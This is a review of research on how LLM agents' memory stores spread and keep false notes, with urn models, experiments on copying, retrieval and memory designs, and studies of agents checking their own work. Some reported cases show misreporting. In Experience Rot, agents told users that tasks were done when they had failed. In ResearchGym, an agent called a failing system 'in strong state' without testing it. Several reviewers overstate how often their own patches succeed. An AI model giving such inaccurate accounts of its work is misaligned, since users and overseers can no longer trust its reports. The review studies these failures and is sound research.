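*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and found that each was more likely to repeat a failed tool call when a record of it was in the context. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the context, and marking it as failed increased the effect further. A note that describes what to avoid may therefore be risky for an agent that runs on a small model, though much larger models may well behave differently.

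### An urn model of the store

These experiments hold the context fixed, but an agent with a store also changes what it will read later. An urn model, in which one draws balls and adds new ones, can represent this.

Suppose the store holds *n* records about one question, and a share *f* of them are false. The agent draws *k* records at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. Let *g* be the probability that this answer is false. The store now has *n* + 1 records, of which *nf* + *g* are false on average, so the expected change in the false share is

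(*nf* + *g*)/(*n* + 1) − *f* = (*g* − *f*)/(*n* + 1).

The share of false answers in the store tends to rise if the agent's new answers are false more often than the stored ones, and to fall if they are false less often.

A store of 20 records with 8 false has *f* = 0.4. In the first case, the agent repeats false records in proportion to their share of what it retrieves, so if two of five retrieved records are false, it gives the false answer 40% of the time. On average, a random draw has the same share of false records as the store, so *g* = 0.4 and the expected change in *f* is zero. The false share becomes 9 out of 21 (42.9%) if the next record is false and 8 out of 21 (38.1%) if it is true. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 40%.

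The false share stays at 40% on average, but it varies between individual stores. In this classic model, called Pólya's urn, the share in each run wanders at first and then settles, because each new record changes it less as the store grows. From this starting point, about 95% of runs settle between 20% and 62% false, and most are near the middle of that range.

Now let the agent draw three records and give the answer that at least two of them support. There are 1,140 ways to choose three records from 20. Of these, 336 contain two false records and 56 contain three, so

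*g* = (336 + 56)/1,140 ≈ 0.344.

This is less than 0.4, so the false share tends to fall. If 12 of the 20 records had been false, the same rule would have given *g* ≈ 0.656, which is more than 0.6, so the share would have tended to rise.

| Rule for answering | Next answer false (8 of 20 false) | Expected share after | Next answer false (12 of 20 false) | Expected share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
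| In proportion to the records drawn | 40.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority of three records | 34.4% | 39.7% | 65.6% | 60.3% |

A single step changes little, but the steps reinforce one another. Under the majority rule, a store that is 40% false becomes 39% false, which makes the next false answer less likely. Most stores that start with 8 false records therefore end up almost entirely true. A few early false answers can still push a store past the halfway point, after which the same rule makes it increasingly false. By a rough approximation, this happens in about one run in ten. Eventually, very few stores have a near-even mix of true and false records.

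### How often real models copy

Chen and colleagues ran this process with language models. They invented a company and a revenue figure for it, such as 68.91 million, so that the answer would not be in any model's training data. The false figure differed from the true one by one digit. In the main experiment, the store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the model received eight records chosen at random and answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the model's answer to the store. The prompt included no warning that records might be wrong.

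They then measured the probability of a false answer for each possible number of false records among the eight. They call this the copy function. The table compares three of their five models with copying in exact proportion to the number of false records.

| False records among the eight | In proportion | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 4% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 3% | 21% | 54% |
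| 6 | 75% | 10% | 71% | 88% |
| 7 | 88% | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma gave the true answer nine times in ten even when six of the eight records were false, but with seven false records it nearly always gave the false answer. Its rate of copying false answers therefore rises far more steeply than the share of false records, as in the majority rule, but with a much higher threshold. Qwen3's rate was always at least equal to the share of false records, though its figure for two false records is based on only 16 observations.

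Averaging the copy function over the possible draws gives *g*(*f*), the chance of a false answer when a share *f* of the store is false. Chen and colleagues write the drift as

d*f*/d*t* = (*g*(*f*) − *f*)/*n*,

which is the urn formula for a store large enough that *n* and *n* + 1 are nearly the same.

To test whether the copy function captures everything relevant about a model, the researchers replaced each model with a program that gave false answers at the model's measured rates. The share of the program's runs that ended mostly false was within about nine percentage points of the model's own share in every case. The results were this close only when the researchers measured the rates on many topics. Rates from three topics predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68% did.

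### Two outcomes from the same starting point

Nothing ever left the store, so it always held the one true record it started with. After 150 false answers, the store would hold 159 false records out of 160, so the highest possible share of false records was 99.4%. Many runs came close to that.

Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with more than half of the store false, 39 ended with less than about 31% false, and 8 ended in between. Those 8 are 3.6% of the runs, whereas an even spread of outcomes would have put 20.6% in that interval. On average, stores ended 79% false, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of that figure, so the average is a poor estimate for any one store.

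The gap in the middle comes from the way models copy. In a control, Chen and colleagues simulated an agent that ignored the store and gave a false answer 30% of the time. Over a third of its runs ended with a store that was between 35% and 50% false.

Two of Gemma's runs diverged at the first step, although each had retrieved seven false records and one true one. In one run, Gemma gave the true answer at that step and in 148 of its 150 answers overall, and the store ended 7% false. In the other, it gave the false answer and repeated it 146 times, and the store ended 99.4% false. In a smaller set of 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome in 12.

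The drift equation did not predict these outcomes well. For four of the five models, it predicted that the false share of the store would fall from 90%, yet most of their runs ended with a mostly false store. One reason may be that the equation treats the eight records as independent draws. When the store has only ten records, nine of them false, any eight must include at least seven false ones. With the copy rates above, Gemma's chance of a false first answer is then about 94%, so the false share tends to rise at the first step. Chen and colleagues say they have no explanation for why the outcome is decided so early.

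A store can end up mostly false without starting that way. With Gemma, the store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs when one record in ten was false at the start, and in 15 of 20 when half were. The first result is hard to reconcile with the table, where Gemma almost never repeated a lone false record. Copying may depend on the topic or the store's history in ways that a single function doesn't capture.

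A mostly false store still contains the truth. In a separate test with stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly between 13% and 23% of the time when asked once. When asked eight times, with a fresh random draw each time, they answered correctly at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. With such a store, an agent's score can drop because its answers have become inconsistent, even though it has lost no information.

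### Real facts and stronger models

Models have no other information about invented companies to check their notes against, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals, using another real capital as the false answer. When all eight records were false, models repeated the falsehood every time for invented companies, 71% of the time for the capitals least familiar to them, and 41% of the time for the most familiar.

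A simple rule then predicted whether the share of false records in the store, *f*, would rise or fall. When *f* is small, a draw of *k* records contains a false one with probability of about *kf*. If the model repeats a lone false record with probability *c*, it adds a false answer with probability of about *kfc*. This is more than *f* only if *c* is greater than 1/*k*, or 12.5% for eight records. The rule was right about the direction in 353 of 360 runs. But these runs began with only 10% of records false, and most of them improved, so always predicting an improvement would also have done well.

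Knowledge from training protected the stores considerably. Of 360 runs on real capitals that started 90% false, 61 (17%) ended mostly false, compared with 79% of those on invented companies. The two experiments did not use exactly the same models, but the difference is large. Most notes that agents need are closer to the invented case, because a model can't know from training the upload limit of a client's website or what a user said last week.

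Chen and colleagues expected stronger models to resist false notes better, and predicted that the store would end up mostly false in fewer than half of their runs. When the companies were invented and the store started 90% false, it ended up mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, or 85% overall. Both models are older than those in the latest Vending-Bench results. A model might reasonably believe nine records over one when it has no other evidence, so the test is weak evidence of how well these models would notice a false note that conflicted with something they could check.

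### Four attempts to keep the store true

The first intervention was checking against an outside source. Chen and colleagues made a fixed number of the 150 new records true and varied only the timing of those true records. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a mostly false store. Each figure is based on 15 runs.

| Checked records | All at the start | Evenly spaced | All at the end |
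|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any checks, 47% of runs ended with a mostly false store, so even 45 checks at the end did not change that share. Much of the advantage of early checks comes from the store being small. Adding 15 true records to a store with 9 false records out of 10 leaves 9 false out of 25, or 36%. Adding 15 to a store of 145 records that is 90% false lowers the false share only to 82%. Early checks also change what the agent reads, and so what it writes, for the rest of the run.

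The percentages are unreliable, since 79% of the unchecked runs ended mostly false with 44 topics, compared with 47% with three. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a larger experiment with 220 runs per schedule, where early checks again left the smallest share of false records. An agent that can check only some of its notes should therefore devote more of its checks to the first notes about a subject.

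The second intervention was a consistency gate, which accepted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. It helped all five models when the store began mostly true and harmed all five when it began mostly false. Once most of the records are false, such a gate rejects corrections. In a further test with three models, the stores ended between 73% and 93% false on average without the gate, and 99.4% false for each model with it. This gate was very simple, and systems that also weigh a record's age or certainty may do better.

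The third intervention, labelling each record with its source, reduced the final share of false records in only two of the five models. It made copying much rarer in some models and more common in others. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared labels that matched whether a record was true, labels assigned at random and labels that were usually misleading. In every model, outcomes were best with accurate labels and worst with misleading ones, but random labels did nearly as badly as misleading ones. Results with partly accurate labels did not consistently fall between these cases. A note's provenance is therefore useful if one source is more reliable than another or if it lets the agent go back and check, but the label "written by the agent" does not by itself establish a difference in reliability or give the agent a way to check.

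A final test replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the agent's own previous answer. When the store began with mostly true records, this seemed to help slightly or make no difference, though not for every topic. When the store began with mostly false records, four models did about as well with the replacement as without it, and one did worse.

### What changes when retrieval is not random

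Chen and colleagues planted the first false records themselves, so their results can't show how often agents fill their own stores with errors. Their agent also answered one question 150 times, wrote down every answer and consulted only its store. An agent in real use would do other things in between, some of which might expose the mistake.

Most real systems rank records by similarity to the question instead of retrieving them at random. When Chen and colleagues did the same, 3% of runs that started with 10% of records false ended with mostly false records, compared with 53% under random retrieval. For runs that started with 90% of records false, the figure rose from 93% under random retrieval to 100% with ranking. Ranking therefore made stores more likely to keep the majority they started with, whether true or false.

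The main reason seems to be that ranking keeps returning the same records. In one check, the agent received the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, while random retrieval never repeated a set. New records hardly affected what the agent read, so a lucky or unlucky run of answers could no longer change where the store ended up. When the researchers fixed some of the eight places and filled the rest at random, the results mostly fell between the two extremes.

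Retrieval by similarity selects notes about the right subject regardless of whether they are correct, so a better ranking method would not necessarily have found the true record. The question was about a company's revenue but didn't contain the figure. Two of three ranking methods gave a true and a false answer identical scores, and the third barely separated them.

### A memory whose entries can be replaced

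The ceiling of 99.4% and the permanent survival of the true record both depend on a store that never deletes anything. The opposite case is RoMeRL, the fixed-size memory that Yang and colleagues designed, whose four slots for each task hold:

- the most efficient success so far
- the first success after a failure
- a failed attempt that has since proved useful
- the most recent failure

A false or misleading entry disappears as soon as a new trajectory takes its slot, however many times the agent has used it. Yang and colleagues proved a bound on the long-run share of bad slots. If a clean slot goes bad in 5% of updates and a bad one is replaced by a clean one in 20%, that share is at most 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. This holds whether the memory started out clean or full of errors. In the stores that Chen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the first few answers could have a permanent effect.

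Yang and colleagues tested this with an agent working on operating-system tasks. They made 10% of the entries in the first round irrelevant or misleading, then inspected the agent's memory after ten rounds.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Bad entries remaining |
|---|---|---|
| MemRL, which keeps every trajectory | 79.2% | 1.02% |
| MemRL, retrieving rarely used entries more often | 78.4% | 1.20% |
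| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 0.15% |

The share of bad entries in MemRL fell from 10% to about 1%, which is roughly what dilution alone would produce if each round added the same number of entries, so most of the bad ones were probably still there. RoMeRL ended with a much smaller memory and a lower share of bad entries, which suggests that it removed them. Its task completion rate was a modest 2.8 percentage points higher than MemRL's.

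When the agent replaces an entry, it can overwrite a good one as easily as a bad one, and the rules for filling the slots depend on it knowing which attempts succeeded. The bound also guarantees little unless the agent replaces bad entries faster than new bad ones appear. Yang and colleagues did not measure either rate, because that would require running tasks with and without each entry to see what it contributed.

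Another option is to keep competing conclusions in the store. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 design by Liao and colleagues that stores each conclusion with a probability and updates that probability as new observations arrive. It deletes nothing, and the agent sees the alternatives together. In an ordinary store, an agent's own repeated mistakes raise a false conclusion's share of the records. Nobody has tested whether they would also gradually raise its probability in this design.

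Many working stores lie between the two extremes. According to Chen and colleagues, they usually keep every record, but the agent sees only a limited window of them. A true record can then remain in the store and have no effect because the agent never reads it.

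## How acting on a false note protects it from refutation

An agent gets new evidence from the results of its actions, but this evidence often fails to expose a false note because the note affects which results the agent gets. The note may stop the agent from trying an action at all, or the agent may test the note in a way that would give the same result whether it were true or false. The agent's actions also leave records from which it can relearn the mistake.

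### When a note stops further attempts

Du's agent, which avoids an API call because it once failed, has a problem that Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People and organisations tend to repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so if an option starts badly by chance, they stop using it and never find out how good it is. This biases them against risky or new options.

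Suppose an action works 60% of the time. About one agent in six (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) will fail on both of its first two attempts. If such an agent notes that the action doesn't work and then tries it in only 5% of sessions, each session has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 chance of a success. The first success will take about 33 sessions (1/0.03) on average, and about one such agent in 20 will still have had no success after 100 sessions.

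The opposite mistake is much shorter-lived, because an agent that believes the action always works will use it in every session and see its first failure after 2.5 sessions on average.

This asymmetry distorts beliefs even when every agent records its results accurately. If the action works 60% of the time and 100 agents each try it twice, on average 84 of them will see at least one success, keep using it and eventually learn its true success rate. The other 16 will give up and go on believing that it never works. The average estimate across all 100 agents will then be about 50% instead of 60%.

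Occasional retries reduce the bias but don't remove it. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when a learner still tries a disliked option, but less often. Most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability still underestimate an option's value.

Agents show the same pattern in games with unfamiliar rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) presents 20 text games whose hidden rules players have to discover over several episodes. In one, GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems, and gems into more valuable gems. After a failed combination, an agent running Claude Opus 5 concluded, "never combine tier-3 gems". It treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

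Another Opus 5 agent used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt between episodes. The agent had tried combining gems only once, jade with opal, and got slag. Its prompt for the fifth episode then banned all such combinations of second- and third-tier gems, including one that would have worked. The ban made it harder for the agent to improve its score, though it didn't cause the plateau, because the agent had already scored 83 in each of the two previous episodes.

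A retry can overturn such a note within minutes. One agent in *Is this machine playing?* had recorded as fact that it couldn't place a certain rock. In its second hour it tried again at a greater height and succeeded. It then used the rock as a step to reach the highest point on the island, which it had failed to reach an hour earlier. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, which may have helped. The change of height may also have mattered, since repeating the failed attempt exactly might have seemed to confirm the note.

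### Exploration as a repair

The obvious repair is exploration, which here means retrying actions that the notes rule out. More retries expose a false note sooner but waste more effort if the note is true. For an action that either works 60% of the time or never works, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share of sessions with a retry | Average sessions until the first success, if the note is false | Wasted attempts per 100 sessions, if the note is true |
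|---|---|---|
| 1% | 167 | 1 |
| 5% | 33 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 3 | 50 |

Denrell and March describe the same trade-off for learning in general. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory weakens the hot stove effect, because the learner returns to options it would otherwise have dropped, but the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

An agent can improve on a fixed retry rate by recording how much evidence it has. With the action above, two failures in a row happen 16% of the time, but ten in a row only about 0.01%. A later reader can tell from "failed 2 of 2 times on 3 March" that another try is worthwhile, but not from "does not work". Some actions, such as deleting data or spending money, are too dangerous to retry freely, so the agent needs a safe copy to practise them on.

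Li and colleagues argue, partly from a comparison with human players, that agents explore too little. In games that stayed the same between episodes, they measured how similar each sequence of actions was to the previous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for humans and 0.66 for agents. When their score had just fallen, humans went on to beat their own record in the following episode in 33% of cases, and agents did so in 22%.

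However, these humans were the three best of the 21 to 30 people who played each game, while the agent data covered every run of six methods with Opus 5, including one that kept no memory between episodes. Across all players and games, the average human's best score was lower than that of all but one of the AI systems. The comparison suggests that successful players vary their actions more, but not that people in general explore more than agents. People also stop testing, as in a game about predicting a hidden machine's outputs, where one of the two best players tested 40 inputs in the first episode and none in the last.

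### Results that look the same either way

A retry helps only if its result depends on whether the note is true. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the note is true by its probability if the note is false. Multiplying the old odds that the note is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

Two failures of the action above are certain if it never works and have a probability of 0.16 if it works 60% of the time, so they are 6.25 times as likely (1/0.16) if it never works. If the agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the action never works (a probability of 20%), the two failures raise them to about 1.6 to 1 (61%). The failures are evidence that the action never works, but not enough to justify the word "never".

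A result that is equally likely whether the note is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's confidence, however often it occurs. If the agent wrongly treats each such result as twice as likely when the note is true, eight of them will multiply its odds by 2⁸ = 256. Odds of 1 to 4 would become 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%, without any evidence for the note. Claude's deliberate blackouts at Mt. Moon produced results of this kind, because losing would return it to the same Pokémon Center whether or not it had cleared the cave.

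*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent that drew a lesson from similarly ambiguous results while learning to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the success signal came while the agent was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place, so the signal might have come without the adjustment. The agent's memory included the caveat that a late intervention "can precede success without proving its exact mechanism", but still contained advice to make such adjustments. The agent succeeded in 5 of 20 test episodes with this memory, though the advice may not have caused the failures.

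*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) systematically studied uninformative results, using notes and habits that were right until the agent's tools changed. Six models worked with a simulated calendar, task list and mail client. In one case, an agent had learned to enter participants under "attendees", but the calendar then renamed this field "guests" without notice. When the agent used the old name, the calendar replied that it had accepted the request but stored an event with no participants. A correct request got the same reply, so the reply gave no evidence about which name was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). Yet in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

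Agents without any experience of the tools did much better after such a change.

| Documentation | No experience | Outdated experience | Valid experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 26–49% | 100% |
| Leaves out what a value means | 63% | 23% | 100% |

Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs. The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Each earlier success was good evidence, but only about the old version of the tool. Real services can behave like these simulated ones. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five live interfaces ignored an unrecognised field without reporting an error.

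A better test is to read back what the tool has stored, which shows whether the event has participants. An instruction to do this raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. It also raised model calls per task from about 3 to 6.5 with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation. Announcing that the service had changed, without this instruction, raised success only to 50%.

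Xu and colleagues also had the service return the stored record with every reply, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake but made no further attempt to fix it.

Agents can design good tests without being told to. An agent on the simulated island noticed that blocks flew unusually far when it threw them while jumping, and proposed that a block takes on the thrower's speed. It correctly predicted that a block would go less far if the agent threw it while falling. This result would have been surprising if the idea were wrong, so it was strong evidence. But an agent on the same island also compared throws that weren't alike and concluded that a ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation had no aerodynamics.

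In the game about the hidden machine, an Opus 5 agent found a rule that fitted its data, then checked mathematically whether any other rule would fit equally well. If one had, the check would have shown that the agent needed different data.

### How a deleted lesson can return

After someone deletes a false lesson, the agent can also infer it again from trajectories it produced while following that lesson. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

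The agent that wrongly believed in a 25 MB upload limit split every large file, so its logs show dozens of successful uploads, all small. After someone deletes the note, the agent may read those logs and conclude that uploads succeed because the files are split.

Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities:

- *q*, the chance that the records from which the agent learns include one it produced with a false lesson in its context
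- *α*, the chance that the new lesson is then false as well
- *η*, the chance that the agent then stores it

Each time the agent writes a lesson, the probability that a false one arises in this way and enters the store is *q* × *α* × *η*. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, that would be 10%. Deleting the old lesson doesn't change the existing records, so *q* stays high while the agent keeps learning from them.

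There is good evidence that a lesson shapes the trajectory. In both sets of runs, the stored routine that kept Zhang and colleagues' WebShop agent clicking "Next" made it turn pages 2.3 times as much, relative to its other actions. Wang and colleagues gave a model correct or incorrect versions of the same skills on 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 40% of the tasks with the correct versions, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with none. The content of a lesson matters, though the incorrect skills did little worse than no skills.

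The evidence that trajectories then shape later notes and actions is more indirect. When Xu and colleagues had agents write a memory file after their first task, 60% to 73% of the files recorded the field or value that later became outdated. In another experiment, they gave agents a handwritten history of an earlier task. Agents read back the stored result in 84% of runs when the history included that step, and in 17% when it didn't. Agents therefore pick up habits, including good ones, from a record.

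*Hippo* (2026) describes a bad lesson that came from a correct answer. The task was to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, and there were none. The stored lesson was to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold, but it included no reliable way to check. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" although matching projects existed, and it failed all eight attempts at each. A later version of the system excluded lucky successes and produced a lesson on how to check the star counts, and all 24 attempts then succeeded. The earlier version also had access to the correct answer while writing its lesson, and the later one didn't, so either change may explain the improvement.

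The only evidence for the whole loop is an audit by Wang and colleagues. They flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons drawn from trajectories that the agent had produced with a flagged lesson in its context were flagged more often than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points.

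This is weak evidence. An agent probably retrieves the same kinds of lesson on the hardest tasks, so the old and new lessons could both be flagged even if no error passed between them. Wang and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in each group, so readers can't tell whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce. A flag also doesn't show what is wrong with a lesson, and the new lesson may contain a different mistake from the old one.

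A direct test would plant a false lesson in half of the runs, delete it after some tasks, and have the agent write new lessons from its trajectories. It would then compare how often the false claim came back in runs with and without the planted lesson. The AppWorld experiment did the first part of this but measured only task success.

### Keeping trajectories and discarding lessons

In Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, the agent stores its trajectories and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves trajectories from similar past tasks and either reads them directly or uses them to write temporary guidance. The guidance can describe actions that worked, set out a broader plan or warn against past mistakes. After the task, the agent discards any guidance and stores the new trajectory.

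A selector chooses among these four options by how well each did on up to ten similar tasks. It adds a bonus for options with few trials:

bonus = 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of similar tasks and *n* is how many of them used the option. With ten tasks, an option used once gets a bonus of 0.76 and an option used six times gets 0.31, on a scale where a success is worth 1. The selector also picks at random 10% of the time. These rules build in exploration, so that one early failure doesn't rule out an option for good.

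Wang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three models. They ran ten rounds, each with 50 training tasks followed by a test on separate tasks. The memory didn't change during the test. The table shows the success rate after the last round, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All three models |
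|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both (joint memory) | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat joint memory in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Gemma on ScienceWorld, where joint memory completed 56.3% of tasks and Anti-Persistence 54.1%. That difference may be chance, because Anti-Persistence's results there varied widely between runs. Anti-Persistence's average lead over joint memory was almost 19 percentage points with Llama, the weakest model when run without memory, and less than one point with Gemma, the strongest. Stored lessons may therefore do less harm to better models, although three models are too few to be sure.

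The clearest test of storing guidance compared Anti-Persistence with a version that kept its guidance for later tasks. Keeping the guidance lowered success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen. On WebShop, success fell by 12 points with Llama and 7 with Qwen. When Wang and colleagues added a fixed set of lessons that GPT-5.5 had screened and approved, Qwen's success on WebShop still fell from 56% to 44%.

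These results support discarding lessons, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the harm. An agent that read the same bad lesson on every task would also do worse, even if it never inferred the lesson a second time.

The size of the advantage also depends on tuning. The selector discounts older results by a factor of 0.998 for each step back in time. With a factor of 0.99, Qwen's success rate on WebShop fell from 54.0% to 44.7%, below the 50.7% it achieved with stored trajectories alone. In Li and colleagues' games, the results for raw records were mixed. Complete histories of earlier episodes beat all five other methods on every measure with Kimi K3, but two methods that distil experience into prompts or lessons reached higher peak scores with Opus 5.

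Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still persist indirectly under Anti-Persistence. If temporary guidance is false, it still influences a trajectory that the agent keeps, and later guidance based on that trajectory can repeat the error.

The method also requires knowing which trajectories succeeded. The benchmarks supplied this information, but many agents have to judge success themselves. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested a robot agent that labelled its stored runs according to whether it believed they had worked. The memories reduced the number of tool calls but had no consistent effect on success, which the researchers think may be due to false labels.

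Discarding lessons doesn't undo the hot stove effect either. If an agent has avoided an API call for months, every trajectory it retrieves from that time will show it working around the call. New guidance based on those trajectories will probably recommend the same workaround, and the agent won't find out that the call works unless it tries it.

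## Why an agent's own review passes its mistakes

When no test or person checks whether an agent succeeded, the agent has to grade its own work, and the grade affects what it remembers. If it mistakes a failed attempt for a success, it may store the attempt as an example to follow. A second review catches some of these mistakes, but a reviewer that runs on the same model or reads the same notes tends to miss what the agent missed.

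### Early attempts at self-correction

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early agent that learned from its own reviews. The agent attempted a task, an evaluator scored the attempt, and the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, which it read before trying again. For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six tests that the model wrote itself.

With GPT-4, this raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the rate fell from 80% to 77%, probably because the model wrote bad tests. Programs that passed all of the model's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, but only 1.4% of the time on HumanEval. Once a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without checking it again.

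Reflection without tests was worse than no reflection. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with tests and reflection, and 52% with reflection alone. Without tests, it couldn't tell which programs were already right, so it kept editing and broke some of them.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found the same problem in ordinary reasoning. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing an answer that was already right. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, they scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, compared with 88.2%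 for a simple majority vote over nine responses.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model might miss its own mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it fails to use what it knows. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but let the same statement stand in its own answer. Tsui's measure is

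blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model still reaches the right answer 80% of the time when a mistake is in the user's message, but 28% of the time when the mistake is in its own output, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average was 64.5% for the 14 open models Tsui tested, none of which reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

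The models often had the knowledge to correct their errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or even negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary example answers rarely contain a correction, while those written by reasoning models contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

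Tsui planted these errors, however, and real ones are harder to catch. When shown mistakes they had made and missed earlier, now presented as someone else's, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. An agent usually gets its notes back as text to read, not as part of an answer it is still writing, so the blind spot may matter less for notes, but the model will still lack any knowledge it lacked when it wrote them.

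### How well agents check their work in 2026

Newer agents can run commands and look at the results, which gives them evidence that the models of 2023 lacked. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. They found the first moment when each agent had a complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that moment, and ran the official tests. They could then compare the agent's own verdict with the test results.

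| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its solution | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Check exposed the error, if the solution was wrong | 61.4% | 49–72% |
| Solution was wrong, if the check reported an error | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Solution was right, if the check found no error | 51.5% | not given |
| Agent repaired an error it had found | 49.4% | 24–76% |

Multiplying the detection and repair rates suggests that agents found and fixed about 30% of their wrong solutions. Work after the first complete solution raised the success rate by 25 points on average, so review helped these agents, whereas GPT-4 had done worse after it. But if an agent had written "tested and working" whenever its first check found no error, the note would have been false about half the time.

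Training can make agents better at reviewing their own work. Luo and colleagues had small models produce solutions and a stronger model check and repair them, then trained the small models on those checks and repairs. The small models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 points.

Reviewers that can't run the code do much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate whether patches written by the same model would fix 100 real software problems. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

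| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the patch may have made the reviews less useful. For all three models, estimates made before any patch existed separated successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

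Models' favouritism toward their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. The GPT model rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model family's, but Gemini also rated the GPT patches 19 points higher than its own. The estimates were too high in every pairing.

Agents that analyse data or do research also have trouble judging their results. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent predicted how often a repeat of an analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated at 0.34 with the actual results when the data contained a real effect, and at only 0.18 when there was none. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that called its system "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. The agent made such statements after changing its code or starting a job, without testing anything. When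 results were poor, agents blamed the settings or too little training and kept the method.

### What a critic can add from the same context

A critic that reads the same text as the agent has no new evidence about the world. It can still detect what the agent overlooked in that text, such as a repeated action, a contradiction or a skipped step.

*Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes a critic that ran whenever the harness summarised the context, looked for signs that the player was stuck, and gave hints. It sometimes helped a great deal in breaking loops, but it occasionally adopted a hallucination from the main conversation and perpetuated it, much as Claude's critic had done at Mt. Moon. The author judged that it helped more often than it hurt.

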